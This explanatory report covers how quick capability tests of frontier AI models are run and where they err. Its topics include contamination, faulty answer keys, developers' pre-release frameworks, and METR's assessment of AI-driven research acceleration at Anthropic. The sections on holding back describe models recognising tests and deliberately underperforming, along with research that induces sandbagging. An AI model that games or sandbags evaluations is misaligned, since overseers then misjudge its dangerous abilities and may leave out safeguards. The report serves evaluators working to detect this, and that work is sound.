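An evaluator can check directly for contamination by comparing the model's scores on public and fresh questions. If the model is right 80% of the time, the gap between the scores has a margin of error of about 16 points with 50 questions of each kind, so the comparison would reveal only severe contamination. With 200 of each, the margin is about 8 points. The two sets must also be equally hard, which the evaluator can test with an older model that finished training before either set appeared.

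### Wrong answers in the answer key

Even a model that has never seen a question can lose or gain points because the marking is wrong. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found faulty answer keys by looking for questions on which stronger models do worse. They extended the usual formula:

P(agrees with the key) = *c* + (*d* − *c*) × logistic(*a*(*θ* − *b*))

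Here *c* is the chance that a very weak model agrees with the answer key, and *d* is the chance that an extremely strong one does. For each question, Land and Bikel fitted the formula once with *d* = 1 and once with *d* = 0. If *d* = 0 fits better, stronger models agree with the key less often than weaker ones, so the key is probably wrong.

Land and Bikel applied this method to about 21,000 questions and 114 models. GPT-5.4 judged that 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions had wrong answer keys. It combined the opinions of several strong models, so errors shared by all of them could have affected its judgement. Land and Bikel also tried a much simpler method, ranking questions by how many of the ten best models disagreed with the key. This was almost as good, with wrong keys in 91.5% of the top 200.

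Wrong answer keys can also help reveal contamination. One AI model designed to judge answers agreed with 78% of the wrong keys, compared with 38% for similar models. Its developer may have accidentally trained it on the benchmark's answers, or tuned it too closely to that kind of test.

Faulty items are common even in respected benchmarks. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that one of its models often failed, and 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, had serious flaws. Many of the tests rejected correct work because it did not use a particular name or method.

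Recent scores seem too high for a test with those flaws. In Liu and Han's experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 458 of 492 tasks in one run without internet access. If at least 82 of the full 500 tasks are flawed, the model must have passed at least 40 of the flawed ones. It may have guessed the missing requirements or remembered the published repairs.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some tests reject correct work and others accept incomplete work, so a score can be too low or too high.

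In the first version of FrontierMath, 43% of the problems in the three main tiers had errors. Epoch AI allows for this by treating 57% as the highest possible score, so a score of 40% becomes 40/0.57, or about 70%. This adjustment assumes that no model gets credit on a faulty problem. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reported a better remedy, which was to correct 135 problems across all tiers and remove 12.

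One bad question moves a score by 0.1 percentage points on a test of 1,000 questions and by 2 points on a test of 50. A short test drawn at random from a large benchmark has the same share of bad questions on average, but the share varies more. If 5% of the benchmark is faulty, a sample of 50 could easily contain none or five bad questions. However, an expert can check every question on a short test by hand. If there is time to check only a few, the expert should start with those that the strongest models got wrong.

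### When a model holds back

A low score may also mean that the model did not attempt some of the questions. Suppose a model refuses 30% of a set of biology questions and gets 80% of the others right. Its score is 56%, although it may be able to answer far more of the questions correctly. The evaluator should report refusals separately, and should not assume that the model would get 80% of the refused questions right, since those may be harder.

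Models may also recognise that they are being tested and deliberately score below their ability. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, which describes AI developers' practices, advises evaluators to check whether a low score reflects refusal or deliberate underperformance. Developers treat this as a possible source of error in tests of dangerous abilities, where a falsely low score could lead them to leave out safeguards.

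To study how well evaluators can recover hidden ability, researchers have deliberately made models underperform. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), the success of ordinary fine-tuning with only a few examples varied widely between runs, so a single failed attempt to recover an ability is weak evidence that the ability is absent. Because the researchers induced the underperformance, the experiment does not show how often models underperform unprompted.

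A model may fail a task because it did not try. Fifty failures in a row put an upper limit of about 6% on a model's success rate only if it tried, and even 500 failures would not settle whether it did. A quick warning sign is a score far below what the model's other results predict, or below that of a weaker model from the same developer. The evaluator should then investigate before treating the score as an upper limit.

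### Errors in opposite directions

Small budgets, poor harnesses, lost answers, refusals and deliberate underperformance make a model look weaker than it is. Leaked answers, shortcuts and tests that accept incomplete work make it look stronger. Averaging several benchmarks may not cancel these errors, because one faulty set-up can lower every score and one training programme can raise many of them.

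A quick test can show that a model has a dangerous ability much more easily than it can show that the model lacks it. If a model solves private, carefully checked tasks with a basic harness and a small budget, it has the ability, and better conditions could only reveal more. If it fails, the evaluator still has to rule out every error that could have hidden the ability.

Efforts to avoid underestimating a model can lead evaluators to overestimate it. More attempts, more tools and internet access help bring out a model's best performance, but they also give it more chances to find a leaked answer or exploit a weak test. Evaluators can guard against this by reading the successful runs, and a short test may have few enough for one person to read them all.

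## How are quick appraisals used before a model is released?

Because a quick test can miss an ability, developers mostly use quick tests to decide which models need slower tests. A model that scores far below the level of concern can be released after a few days of automated testing. A model that scores close to that level goes to specialists, who may spend weeks trying to get it to help with something dangerous.

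### Comparing a new model with an earlier one

The Frontier Model Forum described industry practice in April 2025, and it calls the step that takes the least effort a relative capability assessment. The developer compares a new model with one it has already assessed. Suppose a developer released a model last year without special safeguards, because thorough tests had found it too weak at biology to help anyone make a weapon. If a new model scores consistently lower on the same biology benchmarks, the developer can reasonably infer that it is safe to release too. If a new model is about as capable as one that the developer made safe with particular safeguards, the developer can release it with the same safeguards.

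These comparisons rely mainly on automated benchmarks and take days. Developers may begin with part of a benchmark and run the rest only if the first results come near an area of concern. Some skip the process for models trained with less than a set amount of computing power, unless the model specialises in a field such as biological sequences.

Comparison works less well near a threshold, where a small gain in score could mean an important gain in ability. Many developers therefore decide in advance how large a rise in score, or how long a gap since the last full assessment, will trigger a new one. A new kind of ability can also justify closer testing. For example, a model that can follow laboratory work through a camera might help a novice more than a stronger model that only handles text. Surprisingly low scores should also be checked, since the test may be set up wrongly or the model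 may be deliberately underperforming.

When a comparison isn't enough to clear a model, developers test it for specific skills that experts think an attacker would need to cause serious harm, such as carrying out laboratory procedures. The Forum calls this a bottleneck assessment and says it takes a few days to a couple of weeks. Testers often use a version of the model with weaker safety restrictions, since a determined attacker might be able to remove them. If the model lacks a necessary skill, the risk is probably low. But the experts may be wrong about which skills are necessary, and an attacker could get the missing skill from another model.

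The most realistic tests simulate a large part of an attack. Novices attempt a harmless stand-in for the real steps, some with the model's help and some with only ordinary resources. These trials are so expensive that the Forum suggests running them periodically instead of for every release. Small trials can also miss a large effect. If 2 of 20 people succeed without the model and 6 of 20 succeed with it, the gap is 20 percentage points, but the margin of error is about 24 points.

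### The UK institute's question-and-answer tests

The UK AI Security Institute also starts with quick question-and-answer tests. *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, by Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, calls them the "broadest and most rapid tool" in the Institute's collection. The paper was written before February 2025, while the Institute was still called the AI Safety Institute. A model answers hundreds of open-ended questions, usually in 100 to 400 words each, and a second model marks the answers. The Institute prefers open-ended questions because a model can often solve a multiple-choice question by ruling out the wrong options.

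Staff prepare and run a test in five steps:

1. They write questions about a particular risk from the point of view of a particular user. A layperson's question might contain a common misconception. A simple internet search should not be enough to answer it.
2. They write marking guidance for correct, partly correct and incorrect answers. If the guidance demands two points out of a possible five, the question has to ask for two. People or AI systems then try the questions, and the staff revise them, usually two or three times.
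3. They look for the prompts and tools that work best with each model, using one set of questions, and measure the result on another set. The model typically answers each question five times, and they average the marks.
4. They have an AI marker grade the answers and compare its grades with those of experts, typically people with doctorates in the subject.
5. They give the questions to people, so that they can compare the model with, say, novices or specialists.

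Partial marks can show that a model is close to gaining an ability before it succeeds. The marker records refusals separately so the staff can calculate the share of correct answers among all questions and among those the model attempted.

To check the marker, the Institute uses a measure of agreement called Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement/disagreement expected by chance)

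If the marker and the experts disagree on 10 answers out of 100, and chance would produce 50 disagreements, alpha is 0.8. The Institute typically gets 0.75 to 0.90 on finished tests. With ordered grades like these, confusing "correct" with "incorrect" lowers alpha more than confusing "correct" with "partly correct".

A marker that works well on weak models may fail on strong ones. When a new model is much more capable than earlier ones, or comes from an unfamiliar family, experts typically check the marker by grading 50 of the model's answers on each test themselves. This is quick but cannot detect a modest bias. Suppose each answer is either right or wrong, and the marker's grades differ from the experts' on five of the 50. The margin of error on the marker's average bias is about 9 points, so a marker that scores 5 points too high on average could easily pass the check.

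The human results can also be wrong. The Institute found that when it paid people a fixed amount per answer plus a bonus for correct ones, some typed short wrong answers to hard questions and moved on. This makes people look less able than they are, so the model looks more dangerous by comparison.

For a full assessment, the Institute always combines these tests with other methods, such as longer tasks or randomised trials. A model may write laboratory advice as good as an expert's, but only a trial can show whether the advice helps novices do better in the laboratory.

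### What developers let a quick result decide

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses automated "scalable evaluations" to keep up with frequent releases, and periodic "deep dives" by experts to check that the automated tests still work. OpenAI explains in its summary that it has to test more often because it can now improve a model without a major new training run.

OpenAI's framework has two levels of danger, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches "High" in biology if it meaningfully helps someone with basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must then have strong safeguards in place before releasing it. "Critical" covers new kinds of threat, such as a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems without human help. A model at this level needs safeguards even during development.

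OpenAI's leaders make the final decision on whether to release a dangerous model, and a quick result alone does not settle it. The company's internal Safety Advisory Group can recommend release, more testing or stronger protection. If a model may be deliberately underperforming, the testers have to overcome the underperformance or assume a cautious upper limit on its ability.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind timed full assessments by the amount of progress since the last one. Anthropic's 2024 policy required a comprehensive assessment when automated tests showed progress equal to a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods. It also required one after six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework set a goal of testing after every sixfold increase in effective compute and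 every three months of fine-tuning. Google DeepMind designed its early-warning tests to raise an alert before a model reached a dangerous level, leaving time to prepare safeguards.

With rules like these, the developer has to compare each model with the last one that had a full assessment. Otherwise, two successive threefold increases in effective compute would each stay below Anthropic's fourfold trigger, even though together they make a ninefold increase.

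Anthropic and OpenAI changed their practice in 2026. Anthropic published risk reports in February and August that covered the models it had at the time, and METR reviewed the parts about automated research. In May, OpenAI added a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has separate risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

OpenAI then applied its staged approach to the model Astra. It first announced that Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. After more tests, it concluded on 1 September that Astra did, making Astra the first model with that designation, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. The 2025 framework required the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards.

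By then OpenAI was already revising those rules. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out precautions for each stage, beginning with isolated computing environments during research. A test just before release comes too late if the model could do harm inside the company.

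OpenAI also wants developers to share some quick measurements. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common ones in September, and a later proposal includes perplexity, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and a lower number is better. Nobody has to mark any answers, and developers can track the number throughout training. But it cannot show what a model can do with tools or many attempts, and it worked poorly for ranking finished assistants in the study by Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt. OpenAI proposes using it alongside other tests and has not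 fixed a threshold.

### Ruling out a danger

A threshold on a test has to correspond to some level of real danger. *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, from the AI security company Irregular, describes one way to set it. The method groups tasks by difficulty and finds the hardest level at which the model still succeeds at a chosen rate, such as 10%. If a model solves 80% of tasks at level 2, 40% at level 3, 12% at level 4 and 2% at level 5, it is at level 4 by the 10% standard but only at level 2 by a 50% standard. The lower standard makes sense when the concern is an attacker who can keep trying.

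A threat usually requires several skills, and more than one combination may work. A missing skill therefore rules out the threat only if every combination needs it.

Now suppose a developer has a 100-question biology test, and experts have decided that a model capable of scoring 60% needs special safeguards. The margin of error from the choice of questions is about 10 points. The developer also allows 10 points for weak elicitation, since a skilled user might get more out of the model than the testers did. Only a score of about 40% or below clears the model:

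60 − 10 − 10 = 40

A score of 70% or more shows that the model is above the threshold, because better elicitation could only raise the score. A score between the lower cutoff and 70% calls for more testing.

The table compares this rule with a careless one that clears every model scoring below 60%, on the assumption that the quick test really does understate each model's ability by 10 points.

| Score with the best elicitation | Expected score on the quick test | Chance of clearance at 40% or below | Chance of clearance below 60% |
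|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60% | Under 0.1% | 46% |
| 60% | 50% | 3% | 97% |
| 50% | 40% | 54% | Over 99.9% |
| 40% | 30% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

The careless rule would nearly always clear a model that is exactly at the threshold, while the cautious rule would do so only 3% of the time. However, the cautious rule also raises more false alarms. A model whose best score is 50% is below the threshold, but the cautious rule sends it for more testing 46% of the time. A developer that tests 20 such models a year would do about nine unnecessary assessments, which would take 18 weeks of specialists' time if each took two weeks. False alarms would also delay releases, and safeguards added as a precaution might block legitimate biologists.

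Missing a dangerous model can do far more harm than running an unnecessary full assessment. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or seriously injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. If releasing a dangerous model without safeguards has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $200 billion in damage, the expected loss is $200 million. A full assessment that costs $1 million, including the delay, is then worth doing if it has more than a 1-in-200 chance of catching such a model. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers may deliberately include too many models in deeper testing for this reason.

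Better elicitation reduces false alarms more than extra questions do. Using 400 questions instead of 100 cuts the margin of error to 5 points, so the developer can clear models at 45%. Keeping 100 questions but eliciting thoroughly enough to need an allowance of only 2 points raises the cut-off to 48%.

The allowance is also the weakest part of the calculation, because it is a judgement about what the testers missed. If the quick test understates a model's score by 20 points, a model at the threshold will score about 40%, and the cautious rule will clear it more than half the time. Even a good allowance may become too small, because new prompts and tools often appear soon after a release. The Forum therefore suggests giving results an expiry date or leaving extra room for such improvements.

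### How long outside testers get

Outside testers may find what a developer missed, but they depend on the developer for access. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, down from several months. Testers of GPT-4 had six months before its release in 2023, and one said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI's head of preparedness, Johannes Heidecke, defended the pace by saying that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance", according to The Decoder.

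Automation can save a lot of time on question-and-answer tests. It helps less with human trials, or with abilities that testers discover only after weeks of trying different approaches. If some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities took two months to find, a few days of automated tests would have missed them unless someone had already known what to look for.

The US and UK government AI safety institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its full release in December 2024. They called their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources. According to The Decoder, such tests were still voluntary in both countries in April 2025.

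In 2026, METR had 10 business days with Claude Opus 5.5, about as long as it needs for one time-horizon measurement, so it had little time to follow up on a surprising result.

Information from the developer can partly make up for testers' short access to a model. Before the release of GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" from METR. METR (2025) reported that the answers increased its confidence that the measured results were not misleading. The testers still had to trust the answers, but it is easier to hold a company accountable for a false written answer than for an omission.

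### When test scores were not enough

In its longest assessment inside a developer in 2026, METR examined the pace of research at Anthropic, which no test of a single model can measure. In July, Anthropic adopted a new threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains the threshold's two conditions. The company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research. AI must also be a plausible cause of the acceleration, as opposed to more computing power or other resources. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

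Anthropic's models had saturated most of its tests of autonomous research by February, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because it was small and because of how Anthropic framed the questions. Even if all 16 people had given the same answer and were a random sample, as many as 17% of a large staff might have disagreed.

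The new assessment was much more thorough. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, spent 12 August to 29 October at Anthropic. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data. METR's list of the data, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), included training metrics, scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

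The best public evidence on the pace of AI progress is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, its scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval includes 2, so the scores alone cannot show whether the pace has doubled. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. The benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, and the scores do not show what caused the rise.

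METR used the internal evidence to fill these gaps. It concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it.

Outsiders cannot check most of this reasoning. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. The reason is sensible, since faster competitors could add to the danger, but the public has to rely on METR's judgement. A check of how Anthropic divided computing between capabilities and safety was also planned,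 but Anthropic cancelled it before METR had reached a conclusion.

Private data also affected the assessment in an earlier case. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the acceleration from AI below a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version had a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

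On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

The assessment took 11 weeks. At the pace Kinniment and colleagues measured, time horizons grow by about 60% in that time, so assessors who want a thorough result to stay useful have to keep running quick tests after the assessment ends.
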